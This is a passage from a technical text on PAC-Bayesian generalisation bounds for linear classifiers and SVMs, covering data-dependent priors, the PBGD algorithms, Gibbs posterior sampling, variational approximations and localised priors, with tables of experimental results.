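The second bracket is the gradient of F with C_w in place of C. As shown earlier, C_w is also the value of C that makes Catoni's bound tightest for a training risk q and a true risk B. Minimising the kl bound therefore amounts to minimising Catoni's objective while resetting C to C_w at every step. In the running example, where q = 0.1 and B = 0.183, C_w is 0.70.

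The kl objective isn't convex either, but Germain and colleagues observed that it tends to have only one local minimum, and they used a single run of gradient descent. The modest values of C_w may partly explain the lack of other local minima, since F is hardest to minimise when C is large.

### Centring the prior with part of the data

As shown earlier, moving the prior's centre from the origin towards w can greatly reduce the bound. To find a good centre, the learner can set aside r training examples, fit w_p to them, and compute the bound on the other m − r.

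The examples set aside for the prior no longer count in m, so the divergence has to fall by enough to make up for them. In the earlier case of 1000 examples with margins of 0.2, the best w had length 12 and a divergence of 72. If the learner uses half the examples to choose the prior, the bound improves only if the divergence falls below about 33, which means that the prior's centre w_p must lie within about 8.1 units of w.

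The final w may depend on the whole sample, including the examples that determined w_p. The bound remains valid because it holds for every w simultaneously and is computed on the other m − r examples, which had no influence on the prior.

Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor tested this in *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2006) on SVMs with radial kernels, which measure similarity by the distance between inputs. They trained one SVM on part of the sample to get a direction w_r, placed priors at several distances along it, and used the best of these with a union bound. They centred the posterior on a multiple of the weight vector of an SVM trained on the full sample. They used four public datasets with 50 random splits each, and chose the SVM's C and the kernel width by minimising the bound over a grid of 225 settings. The table shows the SVM's test error and the average bound on the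 Gibbs risk when half of the training data was used for the prior.

| Dataset | Bound, prior at origin | Bound, one prior length | Bound, ten prior lengths | Test error, ten lengths | Test error, cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wdbc (breast cancer) | 0.334 | 0.398 | 0.306 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Image | 0.254 | 0.300 | 0.184 | 0.056 | 0.024 |
| Waveform | 0.198 | 0.222 | 0.151 | 0.089 | 0.085 |
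| Ringnorm | 0.212 | 0.265 | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.017 |

With a single prior length, the split made every bound worse. With ten, it improved the bound on all four datasets, by almost half on Ringnorm, and trying 100 or 500 lengths did not help further. The formula includes ln 10 for the choice of length but no term for the choice among the 225 settings, even though that choice also changes the prior. A union bound over the settings would add 5.4 to the numerator. This matters mainly for Wdbc, where only about 228 examples remain for the bound.

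The last column gives the test error when tenfold cross-validation chose the settings instead. This method trains on nine tenths of the data, measures the error on the remaining tenth, and repeats this for each tenth. Cross-validation did clearly better on Image, somewhat better on Ringnorm, and about equally well on the other two. Ambroladze and colleagues note that cross-validation multiplies training time by roughly ten, whereas their bound only doubles it.

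Parrado-Hernández and colleagues went a step further in 2012 and changed the SVM itself. An ordinary SVM keeps w short, but a bound with a moved prior rewards a w that is close to the prior's centre. Their "prior SVM" therefore minimises

‖w − ηw_r‖²/2 + C × (total hinge loss on the remaining examples)

for ten values of the distance η, and keeps the solution with the smallest bound. This is still a convex problem that standard SVM software can solve. They compared it with ordinary SVMs on five datasets, with δ = 0.01.

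| | Digits | Waveform | Pima | Ringnorm | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound: SVM, prior at origin | 0.148 | 0.190 | 0.390 | 0.198 | 0.230 |
| Bound: SVM, prior from half the data | 0.088 | 0.151 | 0.411 | 0.110 | 0.171 |
| Bound: prior SVM | 0.037 | 0.128 | 0.386 | 0.046 | 0.137 |
| Bound: prior SVM, two values of C | 0.033 | 0.126 | 0.341 | 0.041 | 0.113 |
| Test error: prior SVM, two values of C | 0.011 | 0.091 | 0.251 | 0.017 | 0.069 |
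| Test error: cross-validated SVM | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.251 | 0.016 | 0.067 |

For the ordinary SVM, splitting the data loosened the bound only on Pima, which has 768 examples, while the other datasets each have at least 4,600. The prior SVM reduced the bound on every dataset, to about a quarter of its original value on Digits and Ringnorm. Allowing C to differ between the prior and the posterior reduced the bound further. The test errors stayed close to those of an SVM tuned by cross-validation.

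A variant optimises η together with w instead of solving ten problems. Its bounds were slightly larger. With a prior stretched along w_r, for example, they were 0.047 on Digits and 0.147 on Spam. The paper also tested a prior centred on the average of yφ(x) under the unknown distribution. This prior does not require splitting the data, and it gave the smallest bounds for the ordinary SVM on Waveform and Pima.

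### Three algorithms on 19 datasets

Germain and colleagues tested both objectives and both kinds of prior with three algorithms, named PBGD for "PAC-Bayes gradient descent".

PBGD1 minimises the kl bound on all the training data, with w_p = 0.

PBGD2 splits the data in half. It minimises F on the first half for seven values of C, from 1 to 1,000,000, and each solution becomes the centre of a prior. It then minimises the kl bound on the second half for each prior, with δ/7 in place of δ, and keeps the best result. Most of these values of C would make Catoni's bound useless as a guarantee, but PBGD2 uses them only to find good centres.

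PBGD3 minimises F on all the data with w_p = 0 and chooses C by tenfold cross-validation. This is the usual way to train an SVM, but with the probit loss in place of the hinge loss.

The datasets included four pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, three pairs of printed letters, and medical, financial and other problems. Training sets had between 104 and 4,062 examples. In the first experiment, the features were decision stumps, with at most ten thresholds for each attribute, and the baseline was AdaBoost with 200 rounds. For AdaBoost and PBGD3, the researchers kept the direction of w fixed and searched for the length that gave the smallest kl bound. The table gives the bound on the Gibbs risk, which holds with 95 per cent confidence, followed by the test error of h_w.

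| Dataset | AdaBoost | PBGD1 | PBGD2 | PBGD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 0.541 / 0.013 | 0.184 / 0.020 | 0.050 / 0.015 | 0.233 / 0.016 |
| Mushroom | 0.200 / 0.000 | 0.130 / 0.046 | 0.030 / 0.016 | 0.150 / 0.002 |
| Adult | 0.394 / 0.149 | 0.270 / 0.168 | 0.209 / 0.169 | 0.364 / 0.159 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.483 / 0.357 | 0.462 / 0.294 | 0.302 / 0.207 | 0.474 / 0.207 |
| Sonar | 0.644 / 0.231 | 0.579 / 0.269 | 0.547 / 0.173 | 0.622 / 0.125 |
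| Haberman | 0.590 / 0.260 | 0.422 / 0.273 | 0.465 / 0.267 | 0.424 / 0.273 |

PBGD2 had a smaller bound than PBGD1 on 18 of the 19 datasets, often by a factor of two or more. The exception was Haberman, where the split left 72 examples for computing the bound. Germain and colleagues believed that PBGD2's bounds were the smallest training-set bounds yet obtained for a linear classifier.

These bounds apply to the risk of the Gibbs classifier and must be doubled to bound the risk of h_w. On MNIST 1 against 7, the doubled bound for PBGD2 is 0.100, about seven times its test error. The doubled bounds are 0.368 for PBGD1 and 0.466 for PBGD3, and AdaBoost's is vacuous. The doubled bound is below one half, the risk of random guessing, on 12 of the 19 datasets for PBGD2, 7 for PBGD1, 4 for PBGD3 and 1 for AdaBoost.

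PBGD3 had a larger bound than PBGD2 on every dataset except Haberman, but its test error was lower on 14 datasets, tied on 3 and higher on 2. By the researchers' own test, at 95 per cent confidence, the algorithms differed significantly on only 4 of the 19 datasets. PBGD3 was significantly better than PBGD2 only on Mushroom. AdaBoost was significantly better than PBGD1 on Adult and Mushroom, but significantly worse than PBGD2 and PBGD3 on Tic-tac-toe. Germain and colleagues concluded that AdaBoost, PBGD2 and PBGD3 were competitive with one another and generally better than PBGD1.

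The second experiment used a radial kernel on the same datasets, with an SVM as the competitor. The kernel width was chosen by cross-validation for the SVM and PBGD3. For PBGD1 and PBGD2, it was chosen from 15 values using the bound, which required dividing δ by a further factor of 15. On MNIST 1 against 7, the bounds were 0.216 for the SVM, 0.161 for PBGD1, 0.052 for PBGD2 and 0.250 for PBGD3, and all four test errors were between 0.009 and 0.014.

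Again only four datasets showed significant differences. The SVM and PBGD3 performed about equally well, so replacing the hinge loss with the probit loss had little effect on accuracy. PBGD2 was slightly worse, and PBGD1 was worse still.

### Why the best guarantee and the best test error can differ

A bound on a classifier's risk is the sum of its training error and an allowance for how far the risk may exceed that error. The allowance differs between classifiers. A classifier with a small bound has provably low risk, but another with a larger bound may have lower risk.

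The clearest case is Tic-tac-toe with the radial kernel, where PBGD1 returned a classifier with a bound of 0.426 and a test error of 0.365. The SVM had a much worse bound, 0.555, but a test error of 0.081. Fitting this dataset well requires a long w, and with 479 training examples, the added length raises the bound more than the lower training risk reduces it. PBGD1 therefore returns a short w that fits badly. Both bounds exceed one half when doubled, so they give a user little reason to prefer one classifier over the other.

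In their 2012 SVM experiments, Parrado-Hernández and colleagues found the same effect when they varied C. On Waveform and Pima, the bound rose sharply as C increased, while the test error rose only slightly. They concluded that the bounds respond too strongly to the danger of overfitting.

The bound also applies to the Gibbs classifier, whereas the test error is that of h_w. On the letters A and B with the radial kernel, PBGD3's h_w made errors on 0.1 per cent of the test examples, but the Gibbs classifier made errors on 40.8 per cent. Cross-validation chose C by the errors of h_w, which don't depend on the length of w, so it could choose a C that gave a w so short that the Gibbs classifier was close to random guessing. The bound was 0.485 even after the search for the best length.

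Splitting the data can improve the bound without improving the classifier. PBGD2 does much of its learning on the first half of the data, so the prior's centre is already close to w and the divergence is small. It uses the second half mostly to certify the result. PBGD3 can use every example to choose w, which probably explains some of its advantage in test error.

### Ridge and boosting penalties from the KL term

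For Gaussian posteriors, the divergence is exactly the SVM's penalty. In *From PAC-Bayes Bounds to KL Regularization* (2009), Germain, Lacasse and colleagues showed that other standard penalties approximate a divergence when the posterior is a distribution over a finite list of voters instead of a Gaussian.

As in the MinCq algorithm, the list contains n voters and the opposite of each. Q may shift weight only within each pair, so each pair's total weight stays at 1/n. The prior P is uniform over all 2n voters. Let w_i be the weight of voter i minus the weight of its opposite. Then w_i lies between −1/n and 1/n, and the majority vote is the sign of Σ w_i h_i(x), which is a linear classifier whose features are the voters' outputs.

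With u_i = n w_i, the divergence is

KL(Q‖P) = (1/n) Σ [ ((1 + u_i)/2) ln(1 + u_i) + ((1 − u_i)/2) ln(1 − u_i) ].

It is zero when every w_i is zero, and at most ln 2. It also satisfies

KL(Q‖P) ≤ n Σ w_i² ≤ Σ |w_i|.

The middle expression is about twice the divergence for small weights and 1.44 times the divergence when every |w_i| is 1/n. Substituting it for the divergence, using a squared loss and dropping the limits on the weights gives ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus a multiple of ‖w‖². Using an exponential loss instead gives boosting with the same penalty. The last expression gives the penalty on absolute values that statisticians use to push weights to exactly zero.

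The researchers then minimised the objective using the divergence instead of these approximations. The divergence and the two losses are convex in Q, so there are no spurious local minima, unlike with the probit loss. Their algorithm repeatedly picks a pair of opposite voters and shifts weight from one to the other by the amount that minimises the objective, in time proportional to m.

They compared the squared and exponential versions of this algorithm with ridge regression and AdaBoost on 20 datasets, using decision stumps. They concluded that it generally did better than both, but the evidence is weak, since one of the two versions significantly beat ridge regression or AdaBoost on only three datasets. The clearest result was on Ringnorm, where the exponential version had a test error of 0.025, compared with 0.037 for ridge regression and 0.043 for AdaBoost.

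All these results used cross-validation to set C and the scale of the loss. The scales selected this way usually gave a very large bound. Choosing the settings by the bound instead raised test errors. Germain and colleagues inferred that the theory had the right two quantities, the training loss and the divergence, but not yet the right balance between them.

### A bound that can replace cross-validation

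Thiemann, Igel and colleagues (2016), in *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound*, set out to find that balance by minimising a bound. They knew of no earlier case where a PAC-Bayesian bound had been tight enough to compete with cross-validation at this task. In the notation used here, their bound states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior Q and every C between 0 and 2,

R(Q) ≤ R_S(Q)/(1 − C/2) + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ) ) / ( m C(1 − C/2) ).

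It follows from the kl bound in two steps. When p > q, kl(q, p) is at least (p − q)²/(2p), which turns the kl bound into

R(Q) − R_S(Q) ≤ √( 2R(Q) b ),

where b is the right-hand side of the kl bound. The square root is at most C R(Q)/2 + b/C for any C > 0, and solving for R(Q) gives the result. The only random event is the one behind the kl bound, so the learner may choose C after seeing the data without the union bound that Catoni's bound requires.

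For fixed C, the best posterior is the Gibbs posterior with λ = Cm. For a fixed posterior, the best C is

C = 2 / ( 1 + √( 1 + 2m R_S(Q)/(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) ) ).

The learner alternates between these two formulas, and the bound never increases. In the running example, the best C is 0.51 and the bound is 0.206, compared with 0.184 from the kl bound. The learner can avoid this increase by using the new bound only to find Q and then computing the kl bound for that Q. Seldin's 2025 textbook also presents the method as a convenient replacement for a bound whose implicit form is awkward to minimise.

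Alternating could still end at a local minimum, because the bound is not convex in Q and C together. But replacing Q with the Gibbs posterior for each C leaves a function of C alone. Thiemann and colleagues proved that this function has a single minimum, a property called strong quasiconvexity, provided that the training risk does not vary too much under the Gibbs posterior. For a finite list with a uniform prior, this holds if few classifiers have training risks within a certain range above the lowest. With 2,000 examples, 100 classifiers and δ = 0.05, the basic version of the theorem allows up to nine classifiers with training risks between about 0.1 and 17 percentage points above the lowest.

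They also built a case where the function has two local minima. It has 200 examples and about 2.7 million classifiers, one of which makes no errors while all the others err on 10 per cent of the examples. At one minimum the posterior is spread over the imperfect classifiers, and at the other it concentrates on the perfect one. This case has two minima only because there are so many imperfect classifiers. In their experiments on real data, the function was always convex, even where the theorem did not apply.

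The Gibbs posterior is easy to compute over a finite list of classifiers, so the method depends on having a good list. Thiemann and colleagues trained many weak SVMs with radial kernels, each on a small random subset of r examples, and measured each SVM's error on the remaining examples. The proof requires only that this error be independent of the SVM's own training subset, so the subsets may overlap. The bound then holds with m − r in place of m. A subset could be as small as the number of features plus one.

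They compared the resulting weighted vote with a single SVM tuned by fivefold cross-validation, on eight datasets with between 150 and 2,000 training examples. With a fairly small number of weak SVMs, the vote matched or almost matched the single SVM's test error. Training was also much faster, because kernel SVM training time grows faster than the square of the number of examples. The kl bound on the Gibbs risk was, in their words, "exceptionally tight", and the majority vote was only slightly more accurate than the Gibbs classifier.

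Much of this success comes from the choice of list. Its classifiers are already trained, so the bound only needs to account for the choice among them. With 1,000 classifiers and a uniform prior, the divergence is at most ln 1000, or 6.9, while the Gaussian posterior in the margin example had a divergence of 72. Training the SVMs on small subsets also leaves nearly all the data for the bound.

*Optimal PAC-Bayesian Posteriors for Stochastic Classifiers* (2019) considers a finite list of SVMs, each trained with a different regularisation parameter. The learner finds the distribution over these SVMs that minimises a PAC-Bayesian bound, instead of picking one parameter value. When the bound is linear in the training risk and the divergence, and the prior is uniform, the best distribution is a Gibbs posterior, so it gives every SVM some weight.

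### Linear layers and regression since 2025

*MAGDrop* (2025) applies these methods to a neural network by freezing all but the last layer, which is then a linear classifier on the outputs of the earlier layers. As in PBGD2, the learner uses one part of the data to set the centre of a Gaussian prior and the rest to train the posterior and compute a kl bound. The bound again applies to the Gibbs classifier, but the reported accuracy is that of a different predictor derived from the same posterior.

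With a squared loss, the learner does not need gradient descent at all. Under the prior N(0, I), the density of the Gibbs posterior is proportional to

exp( −C Σ (y_i − w·x_i)² − ‖w‖²/2 ).

The exponent is quadratic in w, so the posterior is Gaussian, and its mean is the ridge regression solution. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* uses this for the last layer of a frozen network. If the network learned its features from the examples used in the bound, the learner has to split the sample, because otherwise the set of classifiers and the prior over it depend on those examples.

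The squared loss has no maximum, so the kl bound and Catoni's bound don't apply to it without a further assumption. Earlier work had applied a general bound for unbounded losses to linear regression with one output. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same general bound and treats regression with several outputs, whose errors on the same example may depend on one another, and linear autoencoders, which learn a linear map that reconstructs their input.

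## Computing the Gibbs posterior and sharpening its guarantees

The Gibbs posterior is much harder to compute over all linear classifiers with the 0–1 loss than over a finite list of classifiers. A learner must either draw samples from it or replace it with a simpler distribution, and the choice affects what the learner can guarantee.

### The shape of the posterior

Take the prior N(0, I) over weight vectors v with d entries, one per feature. The density of the Gibbs posterior is proportional to

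exp( −‖v‖²/2 − C k(v) ),

where k(v) is the number of training errors of h_v. This number can change only when v crosses one of the hyperplanes v·x_i = 0, where the predicted label of x_i flips. The m hyperplanes cut the space of weight vectors into cones, and all the vectors in one cone label the training set identically. On each cone, the posterior is the prior multiplied by a constant.

The normalising constant Z is therefore the sum, over all cones, of each cone's prior probability times e^(−Ck). *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* bounds the number of cones by (em/d)^d, which is about 2 × 10^24 for 1000 examples and 10 features. Each term also requires the Gaussian probability of a cone with many faces, for which there is no general formula. Computing Z exactly is feasible only for the smallest problems.

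The cones also connect the posterior to the VC dimension. Catoni restricts the prior to the cone containing a trained classifier and uses the result as the posterior. This posterior has the same training risk as the classifier, and its divergence from the prior is ln(1/p), where p is the cone's prior probability. If all the cones were equally large, the divergence would be at most d ln(em/d), or 56 in the example. The divergence is smaller if the trained classifier's cone is larger than a typical one.

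### Drawing samples

Markov chain Monte Carlo methods change a weight vector by repeated random steps, designed so that the vector's distribution approaches the posterior. The Metropolis algorithm proposes a small random change from v to v′ and divides the posterior density at v′ by the density at v, which cancels Z. It accepts the change if this ratio is at least 1, and otherwise accepts it with probability equal to the ratio. With C = 0.66 and vectors of equal length, it accepts a change that adds one error with probability 0.52 and a change that adds ten errors with probability 0.0014. The chain may therefore take a very long time to get from one group of good classifiers to another if all the classifiers between them make many more errors.

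Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin (2015), in *On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors*, used tempering sequential Monte Carlo as their reference method. It starts with many draws from the prior, which corresponds to λ = 0, and raises λ in steps. At each step it reweights the draws by their training errors, replaces those with low weight with copies of the others, and moves them all with a few Markov chain steps. The method needs little tuning and produces samples for each λ in the sequence, so the learner can choose λ by cross-validation.

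The same samples give an estimate of Z. The rate at which −ln Z grows with λ is the training risk of the Gibbs posterior, so

−ln Z = the area under the curve of R_S(Q_γ), for γ from 0 to λ.

In the earlier example with four classifiers, the training risk falls from 0.167 at γ = 0 to 0.055 at γ = 100, and the area is 7.12. Subtracting λR_S(Q_λ), which is 5.50, leaves the divergence, 1.62. Catoni used this identity in 2007, although Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, thought PAC-Bayesian research had overlooked it.

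Langevin methods propose better steps by using the gradient. They move v a short distance in the direction that lowers λ × (training loss) + ‖v‖²/2, then add Gaussian noise. The 0–1 loss is flat inside every cone, so its gradient carries no information about the data. The learner has to use a smoother loss, such as the sigmoid, and sample from the Gibbs posterior for that loss. The chain converges to exactly this posterior if the Metropolis acceptance rule is added, and to a slightly different distribution otherwise. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics saves time by estimating each gradient from a small batch of examples.

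### When the mixing time is unknown

Catoni was confident that Monte Carlo methods could compute Gibbs posteriors effectively, because Bayesian statisticians have long experience with these methods. A guarantee, however, requires a proof that the sampling Markov chain has run long enough to get close to its target. The number of steps this takes is called the chain's mixing time.

Let ν be the distribution of the chain's output when it stops. The PAC-Bayesian theorem covers ν like any other posterior, and the identity from its proof gives

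λR_S(ν) + KL(ν‖P) = −ln Z + KL(ν‖Q_λ).

Stopping early therefore raises Catoni's objective by exactly KL(ν‖Q_λ). If this divergence were known to be at most 5, adding 5 to the numerator of the bound would give a valid guarantee. But the samples do not show how large the divergence is. A chain stuck among good classifiers may appear to have converged, and the resulting estimate of −ln Z can be too low, which makes the computed bound too small.

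Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, note that exact sampling is intractable even for small λ, and that many approximate samplers have only loose bounds, or none, on their distance from the target distribution. Maurer and colleagues (2026) similarly found that existing convergence guarantees for Langevin methods are too weak to give bounds that are both rigorous and practical on real problems.

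One guarantee does not depend on mixing. It rests on an argument of Harel and colleagues (2026), which Maurer and colleagues build on. A Markov chain's divergence from its stationary distribution never increases, a fact related to the second law of thermodynamics. If the chain starts from a random draw from the prior and has Q_λ as its stationary distribution, then KL(ν‖Q_λ) is at most KL(P‖Q_λ), which equals λR_S(P) + ln Z. Substituting this into the identity makes Z cancel:

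KL(ν‖P) ≤ λ( R_S(P) − R_S(ν) ).

For linear classifiers with the prior N(0, I), R_S(P) is 1/2, because v and −v always predict opposite labels. Suppose m = 1000, δ = 0.05, λ = 100 and R_S(ν) = 0.1. The divergence is then at most 40, and the kl bound with Maurer's 2√m is 0.216 regardless of how many steps the chain has taken. At λ = 660 with the same training risk, the divergence is at most 264 and the bound rises to 0.434. The learner must still estimate R_S(ν) from independent runs and allow for the error in that estimate.

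### Variational approximation

A learner can avoid sampling by choosing a family of manageable distributions and minimising λR_S(Q) + KL(Q‖P) within it. By the same identity, the solution is the member of the family with the smallest KL(Q‖Q_λ). Statisticians call this a variational approximation. The PAC-Bayesian bound holds for the approximation, however far it is from the Gibbs posterior. In 2009, Germain and colleagues minimised the special case of this objective in which the family consists of Gaussians with identity covariance.

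Alquier and colleagues studied three larger Gaussian families: one with a single adjustable variance, one with a separate variance for each weight (the "mean field" family), and one with a full covariance matrix. They used deterministic annealing to cope with the local minima of the 0–1 objective. This method starts at a small λ, where the prior dominates, and tracks the minimum as λ increases.

With the hinge loss the problem is easier. For an example with a = y(w·x) and noise of standard deviation s = σ‖x‖ in its score, the average hinge loss under N(w, σ²I) is

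(1 − a) G((a − 1)/s) + s g((1 − a)/s),

where G is the Gaussian tail probability and g is the standard normal density. This is convex in w and σ together, and so is the whole objective.

The table gives test errors in per cent on seven standard datasets, with settings chosen by cross-validation. The SVM uses a radial kernel, so unlike the other methods it can learn curved boundaries.

| Dataset | Features | Mean field, 0–1 | Full covariance, 0–1 | Sampling, 0–1 | Gaussian, hinge | Kernel SVM |
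|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima | 7 | 31.0 | 21.3 | 22.3 | 21.8 | 30.4 |
| Credit | 60 | 32.0 | 33.6 | 32.0 | 27.2 | 32.0 |
| DNA | 180 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 4.2 | 20.4 |
| SPECTF | 22 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 19.2 | 10.1 |
| Glass | 10 | 34.6 | 19.6 | 23.3 | 26.1 | 4.7 |
| Indian | 11 | 48.0 | 25.5 | 26.2 | 26.2 | 26.8 |
| Breast | 10 | 35.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

The full-covariance approximation did at least as well as sampling on every dataset except Credit, and was much faster. Alquier and colleagues suggest that where it did better, it was more concentrated around the best weight vectors than the Gibbs posterior. The mean field version failed badly on several datasets, either because the family is too small or because the optimiser stopped at a poor local minimum. A poor local minimum seems more likely for Breast, since even this family includes a Gaussian centred on every possible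 w.

The hinge version had a lower average error than the 0–1 versions, 17.9 per cent against 18.8 for the full-covariance approximation. All of this advantage comes from the DNA dataset. On the other six datasets, the hinge version averaged 20.2 per cent and the full-covariance approximation 18.0.

### Comparing with the best classifier

A bound computed from data gives a guarantee for a particular posterior, but it doesn't predict how well the method will do as the sample grows. Excess-risk bounds, also called oracle inequalities, address this by comparing the true risk of the Gibbs posterior with R*, the lowest true risk of any classifier in the class. They can't be computed because R* is unknown, but they show how fast the method's risk approaches R*.

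An excess-risk bound follows from the computable kind. The Hoeffding version of Catoni's bound works in both directions, so with probability at least 1 − δ, R(Q) and R_S(Q) differ by at most

ε(Q) = λ/(8m) + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2/δ) )/λ

for every Q. The Gibbs posterior minimises R_S(Q) + ε(Q). For any other Q, therefore,

R(Q_λ) ≤ R_S(Q) + ε(Q) ≤ R(Q) + 2ε(Q).

Q appears only in the proof, so we can now choose it using the true risk. A natural choice is a narrow Gaussian around the best weight vector w*. Making it √m times narrower than the prior in each of d directions contributes about (d/2) ln m to the divergence.

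The true risk of this Gaussian is close to R* only if small changes in w rarely change predictions. Alquier and colleagues assume that for unit vectors v and w, h_v and h_w disagree on a new input with probability at most c‖v − w‖. This holds for some c whenever the directions of the inputs have a bounded density, and c = 1/2 is enough if the directions are uniform. With λ = √(md) and a Gaussian prior whose variance shrinks as d grows, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

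R(Q_λ) ≤ R* + √(d/m) ln(4e²m) + c/√m + √(d/(4m³)) + 2 ln(2/δ)/√(md).

The same bound holds for all three Gaussian approximations, so replacing the Gibbs posterior with any of them does not affect the rate. With 10 features, the term √(d/m) ln(4e²m) is 1.03 for 1000 examples and 0.054 for a million. The theorem therefore gives the rate, but it does not usefully bound the risk of a classifier trained on 1000 examples, because this term alone exceeds 1.

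The rate improves if classifiers that disagree with h_{w*} are clearly worse. The margin assumption of Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov, which is not about the margins of individual examples, requires that

(probability that h_w and h_{w*} disagree) ≤ K( R(h_w) − R* )

for some constant K and all w. Suppose that h_{w*} gives the right label, but noise flips each label with probability η < 1/2. Each disagreement then costs 1 − 2η in risk on average, so K = 1/(1 − 2η), or 1.25 for η = 0.1. Under this assumption, Alquier and colleagues take λ = 2m/(K + 2), and the excess risk is of order (d ln m)/m. The best possible rate is d/m.

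Here λ grows in proportion to m, whereas without the margin assumption it grows like √m. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' result that a λ proportional to m can leave a lasting excess risk when the labels come from an arbitrary distribution.

If the features are bounded, the excess hinge risk is of order √(d/m) ln(m/d), without any condition on the features' directions. Because the objective is convex, Alquier and colleagues could also bound the risk when the optimiser stops after k steps, which adds a term of order 1/√k. No comparable result is available for a sampler with an unknown mixing time. However, a low hinge risk does not ensure a classification error close to R*. The bound on that error also includes the gap between the lowest hinge risk of any linear classifier and the lowest of any function, which more data cannot reduce.

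### Catoni's localised prior

The factor ln m in these rates comes from the prior. A prior such as N(0, I) puts nearly all its weight on poor classifiers, and the bound charges the posterior for moving away from them. Catoni shows how much of this charge is avoidable. Write Q̄ for the average of the posterior Q over all possible training sets. Then

E_S[KL(Q‖P)] = E_S[KL(Q‖Q̄)] + KL(Q̄‖P).

The first term on the right is the mutual information between the training set and the classifier drawn from Q, and no choice of prior can reduce it. The second term vanishes if P = Q̄. This prior is allowed because Q̄ depends on the data distribution and not on the particular training set, but Q̄ is unknown.

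Catoni approximates it with a Gibbs prior built on the true risk:

P_β(h) proportional to P(h) · exp(−β R(h)).

He takes β smaller than λ, since an average of many posteriors should be less concentrated than each one. Using P_β as the prior is called localisation, because it concentrates the prior near the good classifiers. P_β is unknown too, but it is possible to bound the divergence from it. Subtracting the definitions of the two divergences gives

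KL(Q‖P_β) = KL(Q‖Q_β) + β( R(Q) − R_S(Q) ) + ln E_P[e^(−βR(h))] − ln E_P[e^(−βR_S(h))].

The difference between the two logarithms is at most zero on average over training sets, by Jensen's inequality. The term KL(Q‖Q_β) depends only on the data and known distributions. The term with β contains the unknown R(Q), but we can move it to the other side of the bound, where R(Q) appears with the larger factor λ.

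For Q = Q_β, the divergence term drops out of the bound. When β is below m/2, the true risk of the Gibbs posterior, averaged over training sets, is at most its average training risk divided by 1 − 2β/m. With 1000 examples and β = 100, the average true risk is at most 1.25 times the average training risk.

The version that holds with high probability is similar. For any β below 0.48m fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

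R(Q) ≤ [ βR_S(Q) + KL(Q‖Q_β) + 2 ln(1/δ) ] / [ m( 2 − e^(β/m) − e^(−2β/m) ) ].

To see what happens to the logarithm, let r* be the lowest training risk in the class. Catoni defines the empirical dimension d_e as the smallest number for which R_S(Q_γ) ≤ r* + d_e/γ at every γ. In the example with label noise and uniformly distributed directions, the corresponding number for the true risk is d − 1. The ordinary bound for Q_λ depends on the area under the training-risk curve from 0 to λ, which is at most

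λr* + d_e ln(eλ/d_e).

The localised bound needs only the area from β to λ, which is at most

(λ − β)r* + d_e ln(λ/β).

If λ/β stays fixed as the sample grows, ln(λ/β) is a constant, whereas ln(eλ/d_e) keeps growing.

Catoni's numerical example uses 1000 examples, with d_e = 10, r* = 0.2 and δ = 0.01. With λ = 693 and β = 95, a sharper form of the localised bound limits the true risk of the Gibbs posterior to 0.332, and a simpler linear form gives 0.372. The terms containing d_e are 20 in the localised bound and 52 in the ordinary one. The ordinary bound is 0.355 at its best λ, so localisation helps only slightly here.

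With d_e = 1 and everything else unchanged, the localised bound is about 0.271 at best, while the ordinary one is 0.265. Localisation saves less on the logarithmic term in this case, and the localised bound includes ln(1/δ) twice. Catoni warns that his most sophisticated bounds are generally better only asymptotically, and that their looser constants make them less precise on small samples. Whether a sample is small depends on the number of examples per parameter. Catoni expected users with complex data to have small samples in this sense, so he advised them to try the simplest bounds first.

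### Gibbs priors at the same temperature

Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor (2010), in *Distribution-Dependent PAC-Bayes Priors*, developed Catoni's idea further. They paired the Gibbs posterior Q_λ with the Gibbs prior P_λ, which has the same inverse temperature. Write K for KL(Q_λ‖P_λ). If we add the reverse divergence KL(P_λ‖Q_λ), which is never negative, the normalising constants cancel:

K ≤ λ[ (R(Q_λ) − R_S(Q_λ)) − (R(P_λ) − R_S(P_λ)) ].

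With P_λ as the prior and L = ln(2√m/δ), the square-root bound limits the first difference to √((K + L)/(2m)) and the second to √(L/(2m)) in absolute value. Solving for K gives

K ≤ λ√(2L/m) + λ²/(2m),

which we can insert into the kl bound. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) notes that the method also works for other Gibbs posteriors, and that later work has tightened the limit on K.

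This limit contains neither Z nor the number of features. For m = 1000, δ = 0.05 and λ = 100, the divergence is at most 17 for any class of classifiers and any distribution of the data. The learner needs only the training risk of Q_λ. However, the limit grows like λ²/m. In Catoni's example, if the training risk is as high as d_e allows, the best λ is about 150 and the bound is 0.40, compared with 0.332 from localisation. Lever and colleagues also extended the localised analysis to kernel methods such as SVMs.

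Dziugaite and Roy identified a more basic weakness, which is that the limit on K for a given λ is the same for all data. It must therefore be large enough for the distribution on which Q_λ overfits most. They found that weights sampled at large λ did not overfit real data but did overfit the same data with random labels. A bound that uses the same limit in both cases is then vacuous even when the actual risk is low.

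They instead choose the centre of a Gaussian prior by a single draw from a Gibbs posterior with a small inverse temperature τ. For a loss between 0 and 1, replacing one training example changes the probability of any outcome of this draw by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε = 2τ/m. This property, called differential privacy, limits how much the prior can depend on the training set, so the kl bound still holds if we add ε²/2 + ε√(ln(4/δ)/(2m)) to the right-hand side and replace ln(2√m/δ) with ln(4√m/δ). The learner can then use every example for both the prior and the bound, instead of splitting the data.

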